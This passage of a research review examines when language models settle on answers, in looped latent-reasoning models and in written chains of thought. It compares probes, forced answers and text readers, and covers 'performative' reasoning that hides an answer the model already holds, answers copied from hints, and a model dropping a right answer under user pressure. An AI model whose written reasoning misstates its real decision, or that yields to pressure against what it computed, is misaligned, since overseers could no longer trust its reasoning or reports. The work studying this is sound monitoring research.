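A model that ran the second loop only when its first prediction was wrong would reach 81.8%. A working system doesn't have that information in advance, so Fu and colleagues trained a small network to predict which tokens needed a second loop. Their system used one on about 7% of tokens, most often "But" and "So", which tend to mark a turn in the reasoning. With 1.7 billion parameters, it averaged 51.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for the Ouro-style model.

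Avoiding harmful revisions can explain only part of that gain. The system also has extra weights for the second loop and a different form of attention. When Fu and colleagues forced the system to always stop after one loop, it still averaged 49.6%, so 2.7 of the 4.4 points remained even with no choice about when to loop.

In some models, looping makes more right predictions wrong than wrong ones right. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight looped models, including two versions of Ouro that had received further training in written reasoning. They measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right token is known. In the smaller reasoning version, looping changed 9.1% of predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. In the larger one, the figures were 6.3% and 3.9%.

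Some of this damage may come from running Ouro for six loops when its developers had trained it for four. The basic versions were most accurate after three or four loops and then got worse. But the reasoning versions did best after the first or second loop on most datasets, so the loops beyond the fourth can't be the whole explanation.

Predicting the prompt is also an odd test for a model trained to solve problems. When Liu and colleagues moved the larger reasoning version's predictions away from its first loop, it solved 73.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 61.9%. If the first loop were generally the best one, this change should have lowered the score. The later loops apparently give up some ability to predict ordinary text to produce better solutions, or at least the two abilities don't improve together.

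Huginn's accuracy on prompt tokens rose from 45% after the first loop to 62%, with no such decline, and nearly all of the gain came by loop 10. Across the eight models, 3 to 11% of prompt tokens had a correct prediction after some earlier loop but not after the last. A majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop, so the lost predictions are hard to recover without knowing which loops made them.

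### How early the leading token settles

Most tokens do not follow a trajectory like the starfish one. Olszowiec and colleagues also recorded each token's commitment point, the loop after which the top-ranked candidate no longer changed. In six of the eight models, 76 to 89% of the tokens in the models' own answers had reached this point after the first loop. The exceptions were LoopUS, a converted Qwen model that went from 33% after one loop to 96% after two, and Huginn, which started at 33% and needed 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

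Huginn's top token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token on average, far more often than in any of the other models, so it is an unusual model to base general claims about looped models on.

Part of the contrast between Huginn and Ouro may arise because their loops differ in length. After one loop, Huginn has run eight layers, including those at the beginning and end, while the two sizes of Ouro have run 24 and 48. Huginn reaches 48 layers at loop 11 (2 + 11 × 4 + 2). But the number of layers can't explain the whole contrast, because most tokens in Rec-OLMo, another looped model with a random start, settled after a first loop of only 14 layers.

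The high percentages are also weak evidence about how the models handle hard questions. Many tokens in a written answer follow almost automatically from earlier ones, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. A model could settle 89% of its tokens immediately and still revise the one token that decides between "fish" and "echinoderm". Comparing the models on shortcuts would require running Cui and Ye's questions on all eight.

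Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether difficulty affects the number of answer changes and found that it mostly doesn't. Between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, the number of changes per token rose or fell by less than 0.08 in every model. Only Huginn on plain arithmetic showed a clear trend, from 1.3 changes with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit ones. These results don't refute Cui and Ye's finding that plausible options prolong the process, since Cui and Ye varied the options and not the problem. But they make it less likely that looped models in general spend more effort on harder problems.

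In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top token had settled, and mostly widened that token's lead. Ouro's exit gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that point. The gate learned to continue as long as another loop noticeably reduced the loss, rather than to detect when an answer stops changing. The loss keeps falling as the leading token becomes more probable.

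According to Luo and Yu, the leading answer at a given loop survives such changes exactly when its lead over each competitor is larger than what that competitor gains on it by the end. Raising all four scores equally therefore never changes the answer, however large the increase, and a big gain by the option in fourth place may not change it either.

### No sign of a calculation in steps

Cui and Ye suggest that Huginn does in its hidden states what a chain of thought does in words. If so, one might expect it to work through intermediate results, and Lu and colleagues looked for these in arithmetic problems. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that calculates in steps should first favour 6 and only later 7.

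Huginn answered only 19% of Lu and colleagues' 2,000 questions correctly when told to answer immediately. They selected 67 that it got right and whose intermediate and final results were both single digits. The two results rose in rank together over the first few loops, with the final result ahead from early on. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final one on most questions. Lu and colleagues guess that the model may be re-evaluating its answer, but they leave the reversal unexplained.

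More loops didn't make up for the lack of written reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and didn't improve further with up to 256. With written reasoning, its accuracy was at least 24.9%.

These results are evidence against a hidden chain of thought, at least in this kind of arithmetic, but only weak evidence against backtracking, which requires only that one candidate overtakes another. Lu and colleagues tracked the right answer, the intermediate result and the word "the", so a tempting wrong number could have led for several loops without appearing in their data. Averaging over 67 questions can also hide steps that happen at different times in different questions. Someone could settle this with little extra work by tracking all ten digits in each question and including the questions Huginn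 got wrong.

### Whether an early answer affects the later ones

A change of answer can be interpreted in different ways even when the readings are sound. Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's successive states record its reasoning more faithfully than a written chain of thought, because they feed into the final output and don't just justify it afterwards. As part of their evidence, they have the model judge whether ambiguous pairs of Quora questions mean the same thing, and compare its judgments after different loops.

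If a model's judgment changes from "same" to "different" between loops 2 and 3, the model had not settled on an answer by the end of loop 2. This counts against early settlement, but it doesn't show that the earlier judgment was shallow. When both labels are defensible, a change from one to the other can't be a correction. Without matched pairs that share fewer words, we also can't tell whether shared words produced the first label.

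The early loops may lack information needed for the answer. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models prompts that stated the answer and measured how much attention the last position paid to it in the final layer of the loop. In the first loop, no model attended to the stated answer more than to an average part of the prompt. The smaller basic Ouro then increased its attention sixteenfold within two loops, and Huginn reached the same level more slowly. An answer may change at this stage because information from the decisive words has only just reached the last position, much as "Springfield" may overtake "Chicago" once an ordinary model has retrieved the capital. Three other models never raised their attention above average in that layer, so either this explanation doesn't apply to every model or the information passes through other layers.

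The Jacobian lens, which identifies the words a state makes a model more likely to output, gives some idea of what passes from one loop to the next. Wang and Reid applied it to riddles, such as one about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. They found "Italy", which never appears in the prompt, in Ouro's middle layers in successive loops, but their averaged linear map could not carry it from one loop into the next. Ouro seems to turn its conclusions into a form close to output words at the end of each loop and then rebuild the concept in the next.

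Wang and Reid also changed the states directly by adding or removing the direction for a concept. In Ouro, they had to continue a change through all the remaining loops for it to have its effect, because each loop tended to restore the original content. In Huginn, content carried over, but changes worked only within a span of about two loops, and changing the last span had as much effect as changing all of them. Huginn appears to keep an idea active by recomputing it from the question, which it receives on every pass.

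These interventions fit a simpler process better than they fit "backtracking", which suggests that a model finds a mistake and returns to an earlier point. If "fish" is the leading answer in loop 6 of Huginn, loop 20 may depend little on it, because by then the model has processed the question another fourteen times. The model may drop the answer without detecting that it was wrong.

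## Changes of answer in written reasoning

If a model working on the bat-and-ball problem writes in its chain of thought that the ball costs 10 cents and later that it costs 5, readers can see the change without interpretability tools. A model can also favor an answer for several sentences without stating it. Estimates of how often answers change depend heavily on whether the method detects these unstated answers.

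### Stated candidates and forced answers

In *candidate extraction*, a second language model reads the finished chain of thought and lists each line that answers the question, ignoring intermediate results. It only has to recognize what the question asks for, not solve the problem.

In the other method, researchers cut off the chain of thought after a sentence, add the marker that normally ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, and let the model finish. The result is called a *forced answer*. They do this once before the model has written any reasoning and again after each sentence, which gives a series of answers.

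Both methods are applied here to an invented solution of the bat-and-ball puzzle, with amounts in cents:

| | Sentence | Stated candidate | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing written yet) | | 10 |
| 1 | Let the ball cost x. | | 10 |
| 2 | The bat then costs x + 100. | | 10 |
| 3 | Together that makes 2x + 100 = 110. | | 5 |
| 4 | So 2x = 10. | | 5 |
| 5 | The ball costs 5. | 5 | 5 |
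| 6 | The bat costs 105. | | 5 |
| 7 | Could the ball cost 10 instead? | | 10 |
| 8 | No, the total would be 120. | | 5 |
| 9 | The total has to be 110. | | 5 |
| 10 | So the answer is 5. | 5 | 5 |

Candidate extraction finds the answer 5 twice, so the model appears to have solved the problem on its first try and then confirmed the result. The forced answers change three times, at sentences 3, 7 and 8. The change at sentence 3 is a correction of the shortcut answer, and the stated candidates miss it entirely. The other two changes belong to a brief relapse. (An extractor that counted the question in sentence 7 as a candidate would also find the relapse, but still not the correction.)

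The model has to answer wherever the researchers interrupt it, so an early forced answer may be only a guess or a copy of the last number in the text.

### Reflections that mostly repeat the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used candidate extraction on five sets of mathematics problems, from the fairly easy MATH-500 to AIME, a hard school competition. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 extracted candidates they checked.

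Kang and colleagues call the text between two consecutive candidates a *reflection*. More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning that both candidates were right or the model repeated the same wrong answer. The share that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly below 2%. Reflections that replaced a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with a different one, must therefore make up less than 10% in total. Each candidate is compared with the one before it, not with the first, so a trace that goes from right to wrong and back counts as one loss and one correction, even though its first and last answers are both right.

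The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Since accuracy rose for every model, more traces must have changed from a wrong first answer to a right final one than from right to wrong.

The 2% figure understates how well the models correct themselves. Most first candidates were already right, and each time a model rechecks a right answer, it adds another confirmation to the count. An early-stopping experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a fairer estimate. They trained a small model to detect candidates and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This cut token use by 29.9%, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of the answers were wrong at that point, so continuing would have reduced the number of wrong answers by roughly a fifth.

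A refined version predicts from the question alone whether reflection is likely to help and, if so, lets the model continue to its third candidate answer. It used 24.5% fewer tokens and reached 81.8% accuracy. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy still fell by five points.

The models reflected more on the easier problems. Compared with AIME, they gave their first candidate answer earlier on MATH-500 and followed it with more candidates. Kang and colleagues conclude that the amount of reflection doesn't match the difficulty of the task. However, candidate extraction misses any revision before the first answer, and on a hard problem a model may abandon a failing approach before it has an answer to state. Checking an easy answer also takes little text, which may be one reason models do it so often.

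### Training with more reflection

Training on reflections helps, which is odd if they rarely change the answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on chains of thought cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. All the chains led to the right answer. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems.

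The models trained on chains with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on chains with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first candidates and only 0.3 from later corrections. In two other comparisons, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, similarly raised the accuracy of first candidates by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.3 and 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that chains with more reflection expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem, but they didn't test this.

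Training models on successful corrections didn't teach them to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues built training sets in which the share of problems with a reasoning chain that corrects a wrong answer ranged from 0 to 100%. After training, the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one 4 to 6% of the time, regardless of that share.

*Illusions of reflection* found a similar pattern when models had to write new trick questions. An automatic check identified the faulty ones, and the model analyzed each failure before trying again. Of 120 faults the researchers could classify, 97 recurred in the second attempt. This task is different because it has many acceptable answers and the model receives external feedback that it has failed.

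### Brief flips and lasting switches

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses the forced-answer approach, collecting an answer after every sentence. It tests four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, the latter at two reasoning settings, on four kinds of task. The models answer exam questions with four options, solve mathematics problems with numeric answers, write search queries, and choose software tools.

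The answers often switch to an alternative and back within three sentences. The paper reports about three of these short-lived flips per trace for multiple-choice and numeric tasks. This figure averages the rates for the two task types, roughly 1.6 for multiple choice and 4.6 for numeric answers.

The paper filters out the flips by counting a new answer only after it has held for a set number of consecutive sentences. With a minimum of three, the invented trace has a single switch, from 10 to 5, registered at sentence 5, and the relapse is not counted. The filter uses only past answers, so it can run while the model is still writing. But it registers every switch late and would miss one just before the end.

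The ranges below are for the different models and settings:

| Task | Changes per trace | Changes after filtering | Traces with no change after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.2–4.3 | 0.4–0.8 | 59–73% |
| Numeric answer | 6.8–13.8 | 1.1–2.7 | 13–38% |
| Search query | 0.2–0.9 | 0.0–0.4 | 63–100% |
| Choice of tool | 0.0–0.8 | 0.0–0.1 | 96–100% |

The paper's main result is that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of questions. That average includes tool-choice questions, where it almost never changes its answer. On numeric problems, it made a lasting switch in about three quarters of the traces. "Decide early" therefore describes tool choices well and many exam questions fairly well, but it does not describe mathematics.

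The numeric results are also the hardest to interpret. A model forced to answer mid-calculation may give an intermediate result, so its answer changes every time the calculation advances. Real changes can also be missed, because the paper records only the most probable first token. If the model splits numbers into digits, 15 and 12 count as the same answer because both begin with 1.

After the last switch, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average. This figure seems to leave out traces without a switch, in which all the reasoning comes after the answer is settled. The paper also describes a simple classifier trained to predict from the hidden state whether the current forced answer would be the final one. Stopping Qwen3-4B based on this prediction saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

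### Text written after the answer is reached

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how much reasoning text is redundant. For five models on mathematics and science problems, the study identified the earliest step (usually about a paragraph long) at which the forced answer matched the model's final answer. Between 41 and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

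Min and colleagues describe these tokens as generated after the model has committed to its answer, but the answer can still change and then change back. In the invented trace, the final answer first appears at sentence 3 of ten, so seven sentences follow it, but only two follow the last change. A forced answer can also match the final one by chance, which will happen fairly often on the science questions because they have four options. The 41 to 52% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of the text written after the commitment point.

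The same study provides some of the best evidence that written reasoning corrects answers. Min and colleagues examined two common rules for stopping a model early. One stops the model when three consecutive forced answers agree, and the other when the model gives its forced answer a probability above 0.95. They applied both rules to finished traces and checked what the model went on to answer after each stopping point.

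| | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong when the rule would first stop the model | 64% | 44% |
| Share of these wrong answers that the model later corrected | 55% | 42% |

Multiplying the two percentages for the agreement rule suggests that in roughly a third of the traces, the model gave the same wrong answer at three steps in a row and still ended on the right one. These wrong answers lasted too long to be brief flips. Stopping at such points reduces accuracy. An existing method that stops when consecutive answers agree lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 58.0% to 35.1%. Min and colleagues' method also waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself, and it used 26.2% fewer tokens across the five models with no loss of accuracy on average.

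Min and colleagues found corrections in a third of all traces, whereas Kang and colleagues found that under 2% of reflections correct an answer. The two studies share four of their five problem sets and one of their models, but Kang and colleagues start counting at the first stated candidate answer, which comes after 52 to 83% of the tokens, depending on the model. Most of the corrections that Min and colleagues found probably happen before that, while the model is still working towards an answer it can state. The first stated answer therefore comes late in the chain of thought and is weak evidence of what the model favored at the start.

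### Right answers that models abandon

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave two models with 32 billion parameters budgets of 500 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model tried to finish too soon, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they made it answer.

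DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on 60 AIME problems rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The paper describes running each problem once, but that drop equals about half a problem, which single runs can't produce.

The paper also reports that right-to-wrong changes outnumber wrong-to-right ones from about 7,000 tokens, but this threshold is unreliable because the counts behind it don't match the paper's description of them. According to the paper, each count includes all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the right-to-wrong count grows from 31 to 83. They can't be counts for one budget at a time either, because one of them is 142 and there were only 60 problems.

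Zhou and colleagues read 80 randomly chosen changes from a right answer to a wrong one. They judged that the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer in 54 of them, made a mistake while trying a different method in 16, and lapsed into repetition in 10.

Their example of an abandoned answer is a counting problem from the 2024 AIME. They report that the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had started to double-check, raised the possibility that it had counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198. This harmful revision is more troubling than a calculation slip because the step that caused it looks like careful checking.

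The model's doubts in this example begin with "Wait", the word Zhou and colleagues inserted to prolong the reasoning. If they inserted it here, the change of answer is more like one that follows a user asking "Are you sure?" than an unprompted revision. They also examined 312 traces that passed 8,000 tokens without any prompting. In these traces, right-to-wrong changes still outnumbered wrong-to-right ones beyond 10,000 tokens, by 1.31 to 1. They compared accuracy at different natural lengths too, but models write more on harder problems, so lower accuracy in the longest traces doesn't show that length caused the errors. The eight models Kang and colleagues studied ended their reasoning without intervention, and all of them were more accurate in their final answers than in their first candidate answers.

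Models also abandon correct answers in simpler tasks, such as counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes some models that repeat a count in nearly identical passes until they run out of tokens, sometimes reaching the right number and then abandoning it.

Early errors can also persist. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looks for the first paragraph in which a model makes a wrong assumption or an unjustified leap that restricts the rest of its reasoning. After that paragraph, the model tends to build on the error instead of going back to its source.

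### Shortcuts and planted cues

These studies show that answers change during written reasoning, sometimes for the better, but they provide much less evidence about shortcuts. Nearly all of them use mathematics problems or exam questions without a planted cue, so there is no particular wrong answer to expect from a shortcut. A model that answers an exam question correctly before it writes anything may have recalled the fact or computed the result in a single forward pass. If its early answer is wrong, it may have guessed, made a slip, or given an intermediate result.

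Conflict items would separate these possibilities, but researchers often use them without written reasoning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), for example, generates 600 variants of three cognitive reflection problems. In the bat-and-ball variants, the shortcut answer is always the total minus the difference, and the right answer is half of that. The shortcut would therefore be easy to trace through a chain of thought, but the prompt tells the model to answer with just the number. The car-wash experiments did include step-by-step reasoning but compared only final answers. The reasoning barely changed how well models distinguished conflict items from control items.

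No published study from 2026 appears to trace answers sentence by sentence on matched conflict and control items, although one would be easy to miss in such a fast-moving field. The closest is *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which adds a cue for a wrong answer to medical questions, either misleading evidence or a suggested answer, and tracks that answer's probability through the reasoning of R1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. In traces that ended on the cued answer, its probability typically reached 0.5 about 35% of the way through when the cue was evidence and 72% of the way through when it was a suggested answer.

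The probability of the suggested answer rose while the model was writing, most of all near the end. A quick shortcut that later reasoning has to overturn should have made that probability high from the start, so this doesn't look like one. The paper points out that it has no matched traces without a cue, so part of the late rise may reflect when the model usually settles on an answer.

In traces that resisted the cue, the planted answer's probability fell, again earlier for misleading evidence than for suggested answers. A fall would be expected if the model were correcting itself, but it does not show that the planted answer was ever the most probable one.

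A cue can change the model's answer even after the reasoning ends. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions on which a user repeatedly presses the model, in some rounds by naming a wrong option. Qwen3-32B sometimes ended its reasoning with the right answer but then gave a wrong one. In 84% of these cases, the right letter was still the most probable when the reasoning ended, so candidate extraction and forced answers would both miss most of these switches if applied only to the reasoning. The paper attributes the switches to late attention to the letter the user had named.

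## Whether written reasoning shows when the answer was settled

When a model working on the bat-and-ball problem writes "Wait, could it cost 10 instead?", its answer may still be undecided, or it may be one that would have been 5 if the model had been forced to answer at any point in the previous twenty sentences or the next twenty. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers compare it with a measurement of the model's internal state.

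The word "wait" is by itself a poor sign of whether the model has settled on an answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that the word tends to open a new line of thought ("Wait, but in this case") before the jump in the answer's probability, and a check of something the model has already worked out after it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of internal features that make the word more or less likely. Depending on the feature, the model then starts again, recalls a fact, expresses doubt or double-checks, and much of this can leave the answer unchanged.

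*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) sets a stricter test for an "Aha!" moment. Earlier versions of the model, saved during training, must have failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy midway. The current model's traces that change strategy must also be right more often than its traces overall. This test compares groups of traces, so it can't show whether a particular "wait" changed an answer.

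### A probe, a forced answer and a reader

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of text with internal readings. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions. One was a corrected version of MMLU, and the other was GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each point in the chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

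The first was a *probe*, a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. This one gives every token in the text so far a weight and adds up the weighted hidden states from one layer. In its simplest form, it computes

weightᵢ = softmax(q · hᵢ), taken over all tokens i so far

p(A, B, C, D) = softmax(V · Σ weightᵢhᵢ)

where training sets the vector q and the matrix V. The training examples are chains of thought cut off at random points, each labelled with the answer the model eventually gave. The probe therefore learns to forecast the model's answer, whether or not it is right.

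The second was a forced answer. For the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to that point and named the option the reasoning seemed to be heading toward. It had instructions not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear direction.

Averaged over all positions, the probe predicted R1's answers to new MMLU questions 88% of the time. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, barely above chance, so the answer isn't readable at every token. A probe that Boppana and colleagues trained on random labels scored 28%. They took this as evidence that the real probe reads out an answer instead of working it out, but no probe, however powerful, could learn from random labels to predict answers to new questions. The forced answers are better evidence because the model itself produces them.

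### Recall questions and hard questions

On MMLU, both the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader became accurate only later. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change.

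On GPQA-Diamond, all three predictions started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The probes used on GPQA-Diamond were trained only on MMLU questions, which could have lowered their accuracy, but the forced answers needed no training and show the same pattern.

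This difference probably arises because a model can often retrieve a single fact in one forward pass, whereas a hard science question may need several results, each depending on the one before. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when the model already has a confident answer that the text doesn't reveal. The term suggests pretence, which the measurements can't establish. A model that favors option B and then examines A, C and D may be checking its answer, and a reader asked which option it favors would still have to reply "N/A". On average, though, the checking made little difference to accuracy. When the researchers stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence,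 it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

### Reconsiderations and shifts in confidence

If "wait" marks a real change, it should be rare when the model's answer is never in doubt. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of the 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Gemini applied one of the labels to 2.0% of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the others.

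The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence is too strong for this result. R1's overall rate of 3.8% implies that about one labelled step in seven came from a trace in which the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. Part of the difference between the groups also follows from how the traces were sorted. If the model really changes its answer, the probe's confidence can't stay above 90%, so the trace automatically goes into the other group.

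To test timing more closely, Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. Backtracking and realizations showed no clear trend, and on GPQA-Diamond none of the three did. Reconsiderations were also weak predictors of a shift in the following steps. In GPT-OSS, the words seemed to come before the shift instead. All these patterns changed substantially with the size of the shift and the number of steps, so a reconsideration doesn't reliably show when the answer changed.

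The written reasoning and the probe's reading can still agree closely in a single trace. One question asked what Python 3 would print for a command written in Python 2 style. The probe's reading initially favored the answer that fits Python 2, and it reached 90% after R1 had gone through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the reading moved to another answer, so a 90% reading doesn't mean the answer is final. This looks like a shortcut, prompted by the familiar syntax, that later reasoning overturned, but a matched question about Python 2 would be needed to confirm that.

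### Dating commitment step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the car-wash benchmark) tried to find, without training a probe, when a model commits to an answer. They tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the right answer's token, and they counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

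The two criteria agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% across models and benchmarks. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the model settled on its answer before writing it. Because the method tracks the right answer, a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as uncommitted. The lens also predicts the next token, which at the end of a step is usually the start of another sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a model derives that a sum is at least 16 and writes the number down, yet the reading is 0.00. The reading jumps to 1.00 one step later, when the model writes that the minimum is 16.

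The study's main claim is that most mismatches come after the model has committed to an answer. It bases this on *confabulated steps*, which make up 58% of about 168,000 mismatches. In these steps, the lens and the text disagree and the reading changes by less than 0.02. But a step also meets this definition if the text has already named the right answer and the reading stays low. According to the paper, 85% of confabulated steps are in traces where the lens was not at least two steps ahead of the text. In such traces, there can be little text between an early commitment and the stated answer.

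In a sample of these steps, the reading was mostly high and the committed answer never changed. The paper presents this as a sign that the model wasn't checking anything. But a step qualifies only if the reading barely moves, so the answer could hardly have changed.

Experiments that change the text give firmer results. In 1,733 traces, Li and colleagues replaced the words of one confabulated step with words from another problem's trace. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a different step, but the loss was 8.8 points on one set of logic puzzles. They also cut off the reasoning at a confabulated step and forced an answer. On logical deduction tasks, accuracy was 8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, but there was no difference on competition mathematics or GPQA-Diamond. They chose the step with the highest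 answer probability, which favors that cut. As in *Reasoning Theater*, the written steps seem least necessary where the answer comes early.

### Removing the answer from the hidden state

To test whether their reading has any influence on the output, Li and colleagues weakened the direction d that the output matrix uses for the answer's token:

new h = h − α(h · d)d

Setting α = 1 removes the hidden state's component along d, while α = 10 reverses that component and makes it nine times as large, which pushes the model away from the answer. The reported result uses whichever of the four tested strengths, from 1 to 10, changed the answer's probability most.

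The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, on ProsQA, a planning task with made-up words. At layer 55 of 64, the intervention changed whether the answer was right on 11 of 20 questions (55%). Most other combinations of model, task and layer showed far smaller effects, and several showed none.

Some outputs became incoherent, including one that only repeated the fragment "ump". A model that can no longer write the answer's name will be marked wrong whatever it had decided. The result therefore shows that the direction matters for producing the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about when the model settled on that answer. Pushing just as hard in an unrelated direction would show how much of the 55% is due to general damage. Esakkiraja and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they steered decisions about tools, and a direction from an unrelated true/false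 task flipped none of those decisions.

### An answer supplied in the prompt

An early answer could be a recalled fact, a quick calculation or a shortcut. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the answer's source by running a small Qwen model on 50 school mathematics problems twice, once normally and once with the right answer added to the prompt as a hint. The written solution can look ordinary in both cases.

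After every 30 tokens of reasoning, they collected five forced answers. The measure is

c(t) = share of forced answers after t tokens that match the model's own final answer

They dated commitment to the first point where at least four of the five matched. The median was 72.7% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3.2% with it. Commitment came later in a randomly chosen normal trace than in a randomly chosen hinted one about 88% of the time. This figure was 93% on the 40 problems that the model solved in both versions, so the method isn't just detecting wrong answers.

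The share of the text in which c(t) was falling distinguished honest from hinted reasoning 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and its median was zero in both versions. Shen and colleagues had expected honest reasoning to visibly reverse, with c(t) falling when the model reconsidered, and hinted reasoning not to. The two differed greatly in how long the answer took to arrive. Without the hint, the model usually had no stable answer to abandon and moved from uncertainty to its final answer. With the hint, it had the answer from the start and kept it.

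The measure of reversal also misses the change that matters most for shortcuts, which is a switch from a shortcut answer to a different final answer. If a model's forced answer goes from 10 cents to 5 cents and stays there, c(t) rises from 0 to 1, because it compares each forced answer with the final one. It falls only when a model reaches its final answer, switches away and later returns. The failure of this measure is therefore not evidence that models rarely correct themselves.

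The hint stayed in the prompt for the forced answers, so an early match may just be a copy of it. Such a match is enough to detect that a prompt contains a usable shortcut, which was the aim, but it doesn't show that the model ignored its own calculation. The hint was also always right, so these items are controls. Testing wrong hints would show whether the calculation ever overturns the hint. The model can also commit early because a problem is easy, so the timing is informative only when compared with the same problem without the hint.

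### A forecast or a settled answer

An early probe reading can correctly predict a model's final answer even if the model still needs to reason to reach it. Suppose a probe has learned to predict "walk" or "drive" from hidden states, and the state for the car-wash question represents a dirty car. The probe may have learned that questions about dirty cars end with "drive". The model may not connect the car with the choice until it has written a few sentences, and it might say "walk" if forced to answer at once.

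A probe can also pick up the next few words a model will write instead of its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* trained two probes on the same positions, just before a model named a candidate that it would later reject. On artificial puzzles, one probe identified the name the model was about to write 96.6% of the time, while the other identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing.

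That doesn't explain away the MMLU results. In the same paper, a probe was applied to the whole text of Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe matched the model's wrong answer about 80% of the time, so it wasn't tracking the right one. The two experiments differ in task, model, positions and probe, so comparing them can't show which difference reverses the result. Readings at the end of the reasoning are the least informative about how it began, because *Why2Speak* (2026) notes that they may contain information copied from the text.

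Testing a model without written reasoning helps to show whether a probe is detecting an answer the model already has or forecasting one it has yet to reach. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the reasoning in five small models and four yes/no tasks. The probes' accuracy, measured as the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no", was above 0.9 in most cases but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help most.

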